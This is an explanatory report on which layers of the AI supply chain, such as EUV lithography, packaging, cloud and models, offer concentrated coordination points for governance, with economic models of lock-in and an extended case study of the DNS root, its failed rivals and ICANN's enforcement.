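# Which layers of the AI supply chain have a single coordination point that governance can use

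## When a market settles on one supplier or standard, and how to test for it

The AI supply chain is the series of markets that turn raw materials, machines and software into a working AI system and bring it to users. Buyers in some of these markets choose among many sellers, while in others almost everyone deals with one company or follows one technical standard. A coordination point is a place in the chain where many users must deal with the same party or follow the same standard. Coordination points interest governments because a rule applied there reaches many people at once. For example, an export ministry can more easily keep advanced chips from certain buyers when one company makes the machines that print the chips than when fifty do.

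Governance leverage is the power to make people follow a rule by refusing, setting conditions on or monitoring their access to an input. It is greatest at a chokepoint, a coordination point whose controller can cut users off from something they cannot readily replace. The extreme case is a single root, meaning one supplier, registry or standard that every user must rely on for the system to work. The clearest example is the master directory of the internet's Domain Name System. Anyone can copy it at almost no cost, yet the rivals that tried have failed. In advanced lithography, too, no second company has brought a comparable machine to market, but that monopoly has a different basis. The difference affects who can leave, what leaving costs and how long a rule will hold.

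### The layers, from lithography to payments

Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. Foundries use these machines to make chips that other companies have designed, and packaging plants join each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data quickly. AI chips, most of them graphics processors, do the calculations for training and running models. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out time on them. Distribution covers the app stores that put programs on phones and the repositories from which developers download models. Payment networks move money from customers to sellers and between banks.

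Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration in several of these layers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The index is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A single supplier gives 100² = 10,000, and ten equal suppliers give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same index. US antitrust agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

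| Layer | What the figure covers | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | Joining processor and memory | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three suppliers | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud | Infrastructure revenue | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
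| AI models | Usage on one routing platform | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

These figures are as of July 2026. Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers that a source lists by name, so each index value is a minimum. The paper has no index for AI chips, but it puts one firm's share at 86 per cent, which alone would contribute about 7,400 to the index. For leading-edge foundries it gives only a country share, 92 per cent for Taiwan. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators use the company's technology. Akimitsu's ranking does not include app stores or payments. Among the layers it does include, concentration rises steeply from models back towards chipmaking machines, and some refined minerals further back in the chain score almost as high as lithography.

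### What a concentration figure leaves open

Akimitsu warns against reading the table as a ranking of leverage. He cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who argues that a large market share gives a supplier little power where new firms can enter easily or where the buyer is powerful.

The chatbot market is highly concentrated, but users can switch easily. Gambacorta and Shreeti, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, put ChatGPT's share at 60 per cent in 2024. That share alone would add 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is twice the official threshold for high concentration and not far below the figure for high-bandwidth memory. Yet a user can open another chatbot in a minute, or keep both. Switching is harder for buyers of high-bandwidth memory, because there are only three suppliers and all of them may be sold out.

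For cloud computing, the index is misleading in the opposite direction. The worldwide figure is below 1,800, which suggests that customers can readily change supplier. But *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, reports that fewer than one per cent of British cloud customers change provider in a year, and that 59 per cent of organisations name the difficulty and expense of switching as their top concern about the market. The low switching rate proves little by itself, since satisfied customers also stay, but together with the survey answer it looks more like lock-in. The paper also puts Amazon and Microsoft's combined share of British cloud revenue at 70 to 80 per cent. Even if that share is 70 per cent and split equally, the British index would be at least 2,450, well above the 1,800 threshold.

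The score therefore depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. Lithography scores 10,000 because Akimitsu counts only EUV machines, which ASML alone makes. Nikon and Canon also sell lithography machines, so a score for the whole lithography market would be lower. The narrow definition is the right one for AI because, according to the OECD, the other two firms' machines lack the precision that AI accelerators require. But Akimitsu had to make that judgement about substitutes before calculating the score. The figure for models has a different weakness. It comes from OpenRouter, which lets developers send work to many models through one connection, so its customers are presumably the ones who switch most readily.

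### How users hold one another in place

A supplier's market share shows how many people use its product. To find out whether they could stop using it, we need to know why they chose it. People choose many products partly because others already use them. Economists call it a network effect when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gave the standard account of how a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct for telephones, because each new subscriber is one more person to call. It is indirect for computers, because programmers write more software for a popular machine. Cars had a milder indirect effect, and foreign makes sold slowly at first because few garages knew how to repair them. In each case, compatibility determines the size of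 the network. All stereo owners belonged to one network because any brand could play the same records, while rival quadraphonic players needed different records, so the value of each depended on its own number of users.

In the model, a buyer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is the product's value to that buyer without a network, minus the cost of making it, and v(y) is the extra value of a network with expected size y. Buyers differ in r, up to a maximum of A. They first form expectations about the size of each network, and then firms decide how much to sell. The result is an equilibrium only if the expectations come true. With two incompatible products, the second firm sells (A + 2v(y₂) − v(y₁))/3. If everyone expects that firm to have no customers, v(y₂) is zero and its sales are (A − v(y₁))/3, which falls to zero once the first firm's network is worth at least A to each user.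 Buyers then avoid the second product because they expect no one else to buy it, even though it costs the same to make and works just as well.

Full compatibility removes this trap because the model then has a single equilibrium, in which the firms divide the market equally. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even where it would benefit society, while small ones tend to favour it even in some cases where its costs exceed its benefits.

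How a market arrives at one standard depends on the sequence of events. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, illustrates this with an imagined island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first drivers use both sides. Then one side gets ahead by chance and the other drivers adopt it. After that, no small inducement will persuade an individual driver to switch.

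Arthur's formal version has two technologies and two kinds of buyer, who arrive in random order. Suppose half the buyers value technology A 20 units more than B, half value B 20 units more than A, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. While the two have similar numbers of adopters, each buyer chooses the one they prefer, and the lead rises and falls at random. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so no one chooses B again. This move to one standard after it gains a large enough lead is called tipping. Someone who knew every buyer's preferences, but not the order of arrival, could not have predicted the winner, and the winner need not be the better technology.

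Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, point out that a firm's decision about compatibility determines whether firms battle to establish the standard or compete within one. Shapiro and Varian (1999), in *The art of standards wars*, call these battles especially bitter where network effects are strong. Varian's lecture slides on *Standards wars* (1998) sort them by whether each contender's technology is compatible with the existing one (an evolution) or not (a revolution), so a war can involve two evolutions, two revolutions, or one of each. Anyone who starts a fork, a rival version of a system whose users need not follow the original's rules, faces the same choice. A compatible fork can reach everyone on the old system from the start but must keep up with changes to it, while an incompatible fork is independent but starts with no users.

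In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) distinguish two kinds of lock-in. Switching costs tie buyers to their own past purchases, for example, because their files are in the old format and their staff know the old software. Network effects tie users to each other, and when people choose in sequence, the early choices create what they call collective switching costs, which no individual can overcome alone. They add that lock-in is seldom absolute.

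### The arithmetic of leaving

A small example shows how the two ties combine. A system has 100 users, and each gains 1 unit of benefit from every other user of the same system. Someone launches a fork that gives each user 20 more units, but each user loses 10 by switching. If all 100 switch, each ends up with 99 + 20 − 10 = 109 units, up from 99.

A user deciding alone, when k of the other 99 have already moved, gets 99 − k from staying and k + 20 − 10 from moving. Moving is better only when k + 10 exceeds 99 − k, which requires k to be at least 45. The first person to leave would give up 99 for 10. The fork can therefore be better and easy to join but still have no users. Whoever runs the original can also impose a rule that all 100 users dislike without losing any of them, as long as the rule reduces the value of staying, relative to moving, by less than 89 for each user.

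Switching can benefit users who move as a bloc. If 45 users leave at once, the remaining 55 are then better off moving too, and they follow. Until they do, each member of the bloc gets 54 instead of 99, and afterwards each gets 109. If the members do not trust the rest to follow, the bloc needs at least 91 users to come out ahead on its own. In practice, the outcome depends on whether one decision-maker controls enough users. A government that can order every ministry and state company onto a new system may complete in a week a switch that 45 firms deciding separately would never make.

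A gateway, a technology that lets users of one standard work with users of another, also lowers the barrier, though less than one might expect. We can model it as providing some fraction of the value of contact between users of the two standards, in both directions.

| Share of value the gateway carries | Others who must move before the next user gains |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Half | 40 |
| 80% | 25 |
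| 90% | 0 |

A gateway that provides only half the compatibility users need with a dominant standard barely helps them leave it, but one that provides nine tenths lets the first user switch without waiting for others. This is presumably why the standard's operator can tolerate a poor gateway for years and then fight a good one.

Multi-homing means using two competing systems at the same time. It makes the count irrelevant, because a user who adds the fork and keeps the original still reaches all 99 others. If running both brings the full benefit of the fork, adding it is worthwhile as long as the yearly nuisance of a second system stays below 10. Where users can easily multi-home, threatening to exclude them from one system is a much weaker way to enforce a rule.

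In a market with two distinct groups of users, judging a platform's leverage over one group requires checking whether the other group can use a second platform. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) analysed businesses such as card networks, which need shops to attract cardholders and cardholders to attract shops. It showed that the way a platform divides its charges between the groups matters as well as the total. *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Armstrong, 2006) examined markets where one group uses several platforms and the other uses only one. Suppose each phone owner uses one app store and each developer sells through all of them. A developer can then reach a given phone owner only through that owner's store. Armstrong called this a competitive bottleneck. Platforms compete hard for the group that uses only one of them, and each then has a monopoly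 over access to the people it has won.

### Whether harmful lock-in is common

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long disputed this account. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they challenged its most famous example, the claim that typists remain stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although the later Dvorak layout is better. They argue more broadly that ownership and contracts usually solve the problem, because if a better system would benefit everyone, someone can own it, pay the first users to switch, and profit from the change.

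The example above shows the strength and limits of that argument. A sponsor who compensated each early user for the immediate loss would pay 89 to the first, 87 to the second and so on down to 1 for the forty-fifth. The total is 2,025, about twice the 1,000 that all 100 users together gain from the move. The sponsor could instead promise to pay only if the others failed to follow. If users believe the promise, they all move and the sponsor pays nothing. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, accepts that such contracts can work in theory but observes that they seem uncommon in practice.

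Users might also switch without a sponsor if they can foresee what others will do. When 44 users have moved, the next can see that one more departure will bring everyone else along, so that user moves too. The user before that can foresee this and also moves, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first user. Farrell and Klemperer accept that, by this logic, choosing in sequence removes the worst traps, but only if long chains of such reasoning can be trusted. Each user has to be confident that every later user will reason the same way and wants the same thing. In an early model from 1985, Farrell and Saloner found that users may stay with an old standard too long or rush to a new one too soon.

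Klemperer replies that it does not matter whether the Dvorak keyboard is better. In the 1800s there was clearly a chance that someone would later design a better layout, and nothing in the market could have persuaded the first typists to wait for it. He judges that the broader claim, that network effects seldom matter much, is probably a minority view, which seems fair given the case studies in telecommunications, operating systems and credit cards. The dispute is somewhat less relevant to governance, because a regulator who attaches a rule to a standard needs users to stay when the rule annoys them, whether or not the standard is inferior. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is still a useful warning, because an annoying rule gives a rich sponsor a reason to organise a move to another standard.

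### Suppliers that nobody can copy

If the network gain in the example is zero, users value the product for what it does and don't care who else has it. The fork is still better by 20 and still costs 10 to join, so the first user gains 10 by switching immediately, even if no one else does. But there may be no fork to switch to. If developing one costs 2,000 and the 100 users would together pay at most 1,000 for the improvement, no investor will build it. The incumbent then keeps the whole market, even though no user's choice depends on what the others choose.

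Supply-side concentration is dominance that comes from high fixed costs, know-how and learning. In the case of foundries, the OECD notes that the most advanced plants take years to build and that only very large firms can earn a satisfactory return on them. Learning adds to the advantage, because using a technology helps improve the next version. Arthur gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once they had been flown. Increasing returns can also come from users matching each other. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* illustrates this with railway gauge: a railway benefits more from a gauge when more connecting lines use it. Arthur treats both kinds of increasing return the same way in his equations, and either can lead a market to a single winner.

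Network effects and supply-side concentration create nearly opposite problems for someone who wants to leave. When network effects hold a system together, an alternative is easy to build but of little use until others adopt it too. A railway could lay a kilometre of track in a new gauge, for example, but its trains could not continue onto the existing network. Supply-side concentration makes an alternative very hard to build, but once built it would work even for a lone user. A country that managed to build its own EUV machine could print chips with it even if nobody else bought one.

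Where public money should go therefore depends on why the market is concentrated. If the cause is on the supply side, a government can pay for a substitute, and even an expensive and somewhat inferior one gives it a way out. Funding an alternative achieves almost nothing against network effects, because alternatives were never scarce. The government has to pay users to switch or order them to. Network effects keep almost everyone in place until enough users have switched, and then they push the rest to follow. Supply-side leverage instead fades over years as substitutes arrive, and outsiders can see the factories being built.

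Many layers of the AI supply chain combine high entry costs with network effects. Competing with Nvidia's chips is expensive, and programmers also write for its software, CUDA, because it has become the industry standard. Gambacorta and Shreeti list fixed costs, economies of scale and network effects among the forces that shape these markets. In such cases, it helps to imagine one obstacle gone, for example by asking whether any customer would adopt a perfect copy of the product if one appeared overnight.

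### Cutting off and watching

It matters both whether users can leave and what a controller can do to those who stay. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described two powers that states gain when the central nodes of a global network lie within their jurisdiction. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny an adversary access, and the panopticon effect is the power to gather information from whatever flows through the node.

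Suppliers of most inputs to AI have more leverage from refusing to sell than from raising prices. Akimitsu explains that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a one per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. If a material accounts for a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds only a tenth of one per cent to that cost. But if the supplier withholds the material, the chip can't be made, however much the buyer offers.

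A supplier may be able to withhold its product without being able to see how it is used, or the reverse. A maker of lithography machines knows which factory has each machine and can decline to sell the next one, but it cannot see which models are trained years later on chips from that factory. A cloud company can see more about use because it has customer accounts and records of computing time, but a customer it refuses may be able to rent elsewhere. A rule that depends on the purpose of a computation requires the ability to see use as much as the ability to withhold supply. A high HHI is not evidence of either ability.

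*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to AI. It argues that computing power is unusually governable for four reasons. It is detectable, because large training runs need many chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical goods that a supplier can withhold from a particular buyer. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and know roughly what each can do. Its supply chain is also extremely concentrated. Data and algorithms are hard to control by comparison, since people can copy them at almost no cost.

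The first three reasons are properties of the hardware and will change slowly. The fourth describes a market at a particular time, and rival producers or determined governments can change it. The argument applies most directly to training a model and running it on a large scale. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, nobody can take the copies back. Sim and colleagues list this among the attractions of such models for countries that fear a cut-off. Control over chips still limits how many copies run and how fast, but not who has the model.

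### Six questions for each layer

Sim and colleagues score a country's exposure to a technology by the concentration of supply, the availability of substitutes, the cost of switching and the time needed to replace it. They then ask how important the technology is and whether the government can do anything about the exposure. This test suits a country deciding which dependencies to worry about. Someone deciding where to place a rule also needs to know what the controller can see and whose orders the controller obeys. The six questions below draw on the works above but are not taken from any one of them, and this report applies them to every layer from the naming root to the card networks.

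1. Does the value of the product to one user depend on what others choose? If it does, rivals can be cheap to build and still fail. If it does not, the first working substitute will draw users away one at a time.

2. Can users multi-home or use a gateway? The example suggests that only a very good gateway changes much. In a market with two groups of users, the group that sticks to one system is the one to examine.

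3. How large a group must leave together, and does one decision-maker command it? A threshold of 45 in 100 is a formidable barrier to 45 strangers and a modest one to a large state or a company with most of the traffic.

4. What would a substitute cost, in money and in years? The years usually matter more, since a government that feels threatened may spend without regard to profit and still has to wait for engineers to learn. The answer sets an upper limit on how long supply-side leverage can last.

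5. Can the controller see the use that the rule is meant to govern, and refuse it? A supplier that can only refuse has to make its decision when it sells, on the buyer's word about what comes later. One that can only watch needs somebody else to act on what it finds.

6. Which governments command the controller? A company may answer to the country where it has its headquarters, to another whose technology it builds into its products and to a third where its factories stand. If they disagree, each may be able to block a rule that none of them could impose alone.

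## The DNS root and why its rivals failed

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates memorable names, such as www.example.com, into the numerical addresses computers use to find one another. At the top of the system is the root, a list of every ending a name can have, from .com to .fr. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, oversees what goes on the list. The technology doesn't force anyone to use this list, and since 1996 several rivals have published their own. The rivals were cheap to run and some offered endings that people wanted, but hardly anyone used them. The root therefore keeps its position almost entirely through network effects.

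### How a lookup works

When someone types www.example.com into a browser, the computer passes the name to a program called a resolver, which usually runs at the user's internet provider. ICANN's *A Unique, Authoritative Root for the DNS* (2001), a policy statement better known as ICP-3, describes what the resolver does next:

1. It asks a root server which computers hold the records for .com.
2. It asks one of the .com computers which servers hold the records for example.com.
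3. It asks one of the example.com servers for the address of www.example.com.

To take the first step, the resolver must already have the root servers' addresses, which it reads from its own settings. These settings usually come with the software, and few users have ever looked at them.

All the root servers publish the same document, the root zone file. It lists fewer than 1,500 top-level domains, which are endings such as .com and .de, and the servers responsible for each. The file takes up only a few megabytes because it does not include individual domains such as example.com, or web pages. Most edits are routine. IANA's *Root Operations Audit Report* (2025), a log from the ICANN department that processes changes, lists new contact details for Nigeria's .ng and the removal of a security record from .koeln, the ending for Cologne.

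Several organisations share control of the file. According to *Governance of the DNS root zone* (2025), a commentary on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, ICANN's policy forums decide which top-level domains exist, and the American company Verisign produces the file under an agreement with ICANN. Verisign also signs the file with a key that ICANN's master key authenticates, so that resolvers can detect a forgery. Independent operators then publish it on thirteen named servers, each with copies around the world. There are thirteen because that many addresses fitted into the 512-byte reply that every DNS program could accept. Jon Postel, the computer scientist who ran IANA, chose the early operators informally. The operators pay their own costs, and there is still no settled procedure for removing one.

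Power over the DNS root lies in deciding what the signed root zone file contains. The root servers matter less, because a resolver can download the whole file, check its signature and stop querying them, as Google's public resolver already does.

Even that power depends on the consent of those who run resolvers. Mueller (2001), in *Competing DNS Roots*, points out that whoever controls a resolver's settings chooses which root it uses. An internet provider can switch roots in minutes by replacing the root server addresses stored in its resolver and, if the resolver checks signatures, the stored key.

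### Thirty years of rivals

The first rival roots grew out of a shortage of top-level domains. In the mid-1990s Network Solutions, which registered .com names under a US government contract, began charging $50 a year, and other firms saw how lucrative registration could be. Postel drafted a plan for hundreds of new top-level domains. Several entrepreneurs set up registries expecting to get one, and when the plan stalled in 1996 they put their domains into their own roots. Eugene Kashpureff ran the best-known root, AlterNIC. Karl Denninger claimed .biz and Chris Ambler claimed .web. In 1997 Paul Garrin added Name.Space, with hundreds of top-level domains.

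A root cost very little to run. *uDNS Root Name Servers Taking Shape*, a May 1997 message to a network operators' mailing list, lists three servers for one rival root, and its subject line places them "on a couple ISDN lines" (digital telephone connections).

Mueller cites an estimate that only 0.3 per cent of the world's name servers pointed to any alternate root by mid-2000. He blames this on network effects, but also on thin financing, poor business practice and the operators' inability to work together. The early failures are therefore weak evidence that network effects alone can defeat a rival root.

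New.net was a better test because it had substantial venture capital. In spring 2001 it launched 20 top-level domains, including .shop, .travel and .kids. Users could reach them by installing a browser plug-in, and some mid-sized internet providers enabled them for all their customers. But the plug-in often came bundled with other free software, and anti-spyware tools began to remove it. New.net sued Lavasoft, which made one of these tools, and lost. ICANN later assigned other companies .travel, .xxx, .club and .shop, under which New.net had sold names.

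The older projects did no better. In July 1997 Kashpureff diverted visitors from the official registration website to AlterNIC's, and he pleaded guilty to computer fraud the next year. Name.Space applied to ICANN for a place in the official root in 2000, without success. It sued ICANN over the rules of a later application round and lost in a federal appeals court in 2015.

Newer projects keep their directory on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. *Ethereum Name Service* (2021) describes Handshake, which auctions top-level domains to anyone, as an attempt to replace the DNS root. The Ethereum Name Service sells names under .eth, which people mostly use in place of long account numbers when receiving cryptocurrency. *AuthSC* (2020) reported that the service had held more than 700,000 auctions, but called adoption outside the Ethereum community "practically nonexistent".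 *Blockchain-Based Decentralized Domain Name System* (2025) still found practical use of both systems limited. That paper promotes a system of its own, so its assessment may be too harsh, but anyone can confirm that most browsers fail to open a .eth name.

The .eth names have lasted because they serve a community that wants something DNS never provided. Their owners also keep their ordinary domain names, a practice called multi-homing, so ICANN loses nothing. The service also has its own root, and in 2020 seven individuals jointly held the keys to it.

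### Why the new names were worth so little

Mueller sorts rival roots by how their lists of domain endings relate to the official one. Two roots may recognise each other and keep identical lists, a rival may copy the official list and add endings, or the two may assign the same ending to different registries. The table combines his two compatibility tables and adds the case of mutual recognition.

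| Relation between the roots | Who assigned the name | Works for users of the official root | Works for users of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Either root | Yes | Yes |
| Rival adds endings | Official root | Yes | Yes |
| Rival adds endings | Rival root | No | Yes |
| Conflicting endings | Official root | Yes | No |
| Conflicting endings | Rival root | No | Yes |

Every serious rival up to 2001 copied the official list and added to it. Users lose almost nothing by switching to such a root, because they can still reach every .com and .de site. In the earlier adoption example, by contrast, the first user to leave lost contact with everyone else.

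Names under a rival root are worth little to the people who buy them because few users can reach them. If 0.3 per cent of lookups go through the rival root, a shop with a name under the rival's ending can receive three of every thousand potential visitors, while a shop with a .com name can receive all thousand, including those who use the rival root. If a .com name is worth $35 a year to its owner and a name's value is proportional to the number of people who can use it, the same word under the rival's ending is worth about ten cents a year. Few shops buy such names, so users find little new when they switch, and even a free plug-in is hardly worth installing.

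Mueller thought that a company with enough users could break this circle. If America Online, Microsoft or a browser maker had preset its software to use a larger root, millions of people would have switched to it without noticing. None did. Such a company would have had to handle complaints whenever a link worked for the sender but not for the recipient, and it had little to gain from selling names that cost $20 to $50 a year.

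### The .biz collision

The operator of the official root can also undermine a rival's names by assigning them to someone else. Denninger abandoned .biz in 1998, and in spring 2000 businesswoman Leah Gallegos took it over and ran it in an alternate root. That November, ICANN gave .biz to a joint venture between NeuStar and Melbourne IT. The same .biz name could then lead to two different websites, depending on which root the visitor used.

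Gallegos had started her .biz first, but nearly everyone's resolver used ICANN's root. Any provider that kept her version would have cut its customers off from the official .biz, which was about to have far more names. She told a congressional hearing in February 2001 that ICANN was driving her out of business. Mueller observes that ICANN, not the alternate root, created the incompatibility.

At the same meeting, ICANN's board declined to give .web to a consortium of registrars that had asked for it. Vint Cerf, a board member and one of the internet's designers, objected that Ambler's company was already using the name. Another member, Hans Kraijenbrink, replied that ICANN should recognise no claim from outside its own process. Cerf won a close vote, and the consortium received .info instead. Ambler's earlier use only delayed the auction of the official .web, which a company funded by Verisign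 won in 2016 with a bid of $135 million.

Mueller notes that if New.net had built up enough customers under .hola, a company that received .hola from ICANN might have failed to sell any names. ICANN's advantage over Gallegos came from the number of resolvers that followed it, and ICANN would have lost that advantage if they had stopped.

### Whether rivals should exist

In May 2000 the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical design, backed the official root. Its statement, RFC 2826, held that "it is not technically feasible for there to be more than one root". ICP-3, published in July 2001, listed the harms that rival roots could cause. Two people could type the same address and reach different sites, which is dangerous if a payment is involved, and an e-mail could go to the wrong person. Most users could not predict these errors, because someone else had configured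 their resolver. Resolvers also store and share answers without marking which root they came from, so a record from a rival root could mislead people who had never chosen to use that root.

Mueller replies that the board's claim was false as written, since several roots were already running on the same protocol and software. The board could show only that having several roots may cause incompatibility, and whether extra names are worth that risk is a question for economics and policy. He adds that claims of serious disruption apply only where two roots assign the same ending to different registries. In his view, ICANN's defenders conflated conflicting roots with those that only add names.

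He is right about feasibility but somewhat understates the problems with roots that add names. A link that uses an added ending fails when someone forwards it to a user of the official root. Two rivals can also conflict with each other even if each is compatible with ICANN, as Name.Space and the Open Root Server Confederation did. Five rivals could avoid such conflicts only by agreeing on a common list, which would recreate a single root among them.

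Mueller's main argument is that rival roots discipline a bad administrator. He says network effects favour the established root so heavily that a rival could win only if ICANN was doing something seriously wrong. But if users will leave only a disastrous administrator, the threat of losing them does little to correct one that is slow or unfair. The reprieve for .web is the clearest sign that rivals influenced ICANN at all in these years.

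### Whether scarcity breeds rivals

Mueller also argues that alternate roots grow when the official root admits few new endings and shrink when it seems about to admit more. His evidence is that the rivals appeared when Postel's plan stalled, faded while people waited for the new ICANN to act, and returned in 2001 after ICANN had approved only seven endings. All the leading operators of rival roots had applied for places in the official root.

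ICANN seems to have known this. In May 2001, its president circulated a draft of ICP-3, *Discussion Draft* (Lynn, 2001), which said that many alternate roots supported registries that had been "unable to gain entry" to the official root. The final text, six weeks later, says only that such registries operate for profit.

Later application rounds allow a longer test.

| Round | Fee for each application | Demand | Top-level domains added |
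|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $50,000 | 43 organisations, nearly 300 names | 7 |
| 2012 | $185,000 | 1,930 applications | More than 1,200 |
| 2026 | $227,000 | 1,610 applications | None by November 2026 |

From 2001 to 2012 ICANN added only a handful of specialised domain endings. New.net did not flourish in those years, so scarcity alone was not enough for a rival to succeed. The 2012 round created many more endings, and Handshake still launched in 2020. Its main appeal was that nobody could take a name away from its owner, which a larger supply of official names would not offer. A defender of Mueller could therefore not explain Handshake's appeal just by pointing out that endings were still limited because ICANN accepted no new applications between 2012 and 2026.

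Scarcity therefore helps explain why people start rival roots, but not whether users follow them. The 2026 round supports this reading. ICANN's *New gTLD Program* (2026) counted 481 applicants in October, and CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* puts the total at 1,610 applications after a few dropped out. Each applicant was willing to pay $227,000 for the chance of a domain ending that works everywhere, although a rival root would have listed the same word for a tiny fraction of that price.

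Mueller expected domain names in non-Latin scripts to give rival roots another chance, because China was already testing endings in Chinese characters in 2001. ICANN has since admitted such endings, including Russia's .рф. Demand for more looks modest, since only 21 applications in the 2026 round were for names in non-Latin scripts or with special characters, according to CircleID's *The 2026 New gTLD Round*.

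### What control of the root has enforced

ICANN exercises its everyday power through contracts. A company that wants a generic ending, such as .shop, must sign a registry agreement. A draft of the current agreement (ICANN, 2026) requires monthly reports, public access to registration data and the reservation of certain names. Registrars, the firms that sell names to the public, need ICANN's accreditation and must bind their customers to a dispute policy for trademarks. To have a name cancelled or transferred under that policy, a trademark owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to the mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

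ICANN can enforce its contracts quickly. On 6 May 2026 it sent Domus, a small registrar, a *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026) over unpaid fees and gave it three weeks to pay. Domus missed the deadline, and ICANN terminated its accreditation on 29 May. A registrar cannot ignore termination, because no other root has names that customers want. Mueller saw that the contracts depend on this exclusivity. If ICANN recognised a rival root, anyone who disliked ICANN's dispute policy could register a name there instead. The Ethereum Name Service, by contrast, had no procedure in 2020 for reassigning a name in a trademark dispute.

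The rules are narrow even where ICANN has a contract. In April 2026 Verisign asked to shut down part of the .name domain, including about 22,000 existing registrations. ICANN agreed after reviewing only security, stability and competition, and did not consider compensation for the holders, according to the German newsletter Domain Brief (*Was eine Registrierung wert ist, wenn die Registry aufhört*). Verisign dropped the plan after registrants objected, according to CircleID (*Verisign Reverses Plan to Eliminate Existing .name Domains and Email Services*).

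#### Postel's redirection

In January 1998 Postel tested who controlled the root. Network Solutions held the master copy of the root file, and the other root servers copied it from there. Postel e-mailed their operators asking them to fetch the file from his machine instead. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five of the twelve did so. He had told neither Network Solutions nor the US government, which funded his work. Users noticed nothing because his file was an exact copy.

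Within days Postel asked the operators to switch back, and he described the episode as a test. Simon (2002) published Postel's messages in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?* and noted that in the original request Postel had called the change a "small step" in a transition and had not mentioned a test. Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser who telephoned Postel, told Simon that Postel had suggested calling it a test to save face. Dave Crocker, another engineer, maintained that it really was a test, in case Network Solutions went rogue.

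A respected engineer redirected nearly half of the secondary root servers with an e-mail, then reversed the change after one telephone call from the White House. No technical barrier prevented either step. The operators acted on his e-mail because they trusted him, and the government prevailed through its power over him.

#### The refusal to remove .ru

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru, .рф and .su. Ukraine also asked for root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg to be shut down, according to Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* summarises his reasons: ICANN has no authority to impose sanctions, its policies do not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative,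 and independent operators run the root servers. He warned that acting on one country's request against another would permanently damage trust in the system.

ICANN could probably have brought about the deletion, since it processes changes to the file. It objected because every government would have learned that its national domain depended on ICANN's opinion of its conduct, and many would have ordered their internet providers to keep a separate list. Commercial sanctions came from sellers further down the chain, who acted on their own. Murphy (2022), a journalist who covers the domain industry, reported that the registrars Namecheap, IONOS, GoDaddy and 101domain had restricted their Russian business.

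#### The long afterlife of .su

The Soviet Union received .su in 1990, about a year before it dissolved, and the domain still has more than 100,000 names. ICANN avoids ruling on what counts as a country by following a list of two-letter codes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IANA's *Retirement of a Country-code Top-level Domain (ccTLD)* explains that when a code leaves the list, the domain gets five years' notice, which ICANN may extend to ten.

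ISO dropped SU from its main list in 1992 but reserved the code in 2008, apparently at the .su registry's request. The dispute is mainly over whether that reservation protects .su. In early 2025 the trade press reported that ICANN had privately told the registry it would retire .su by 2030. ICANN's chief executive then said ICANN had sent no formal notice and had no timeline for one. *The Soviet Union might be safe after all* (Murphy, 2025) reported that ICANN's council of country-code registries reads the retirement policy as applying only if ISO withdraws the reservation too.

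Accounts differ on whether the retirement of .su has begun. CircleID's *Thirty-Five Years Later, Moscow Comes Looking for the Soviet Union's Domain* reports that the registry received formal notice in February 2025, which conflicts with statements from ICANN and the registry. It also fits poorly with IANA's *Delegation Record for .SU*, updated in August 2026, which shows no retirement date, although the procedure requires one once notice has been given. The real change in 2026 was a Russian law that did not need ICANN's permission. Since 1 September, it has required anyone who registers, renews or edits a .su name to prove their identity to the state.

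### Why the root can govern names but not content

The root zone file has one entry for each top-level domain. To remove a single .com web page by editing this file, an administrator would have to delete all of .com, which contains more than 150 million names. The root servers receive requests for names, not the content of pages, and they receive far fewer requests than people make because resolvers cache earlier answers.

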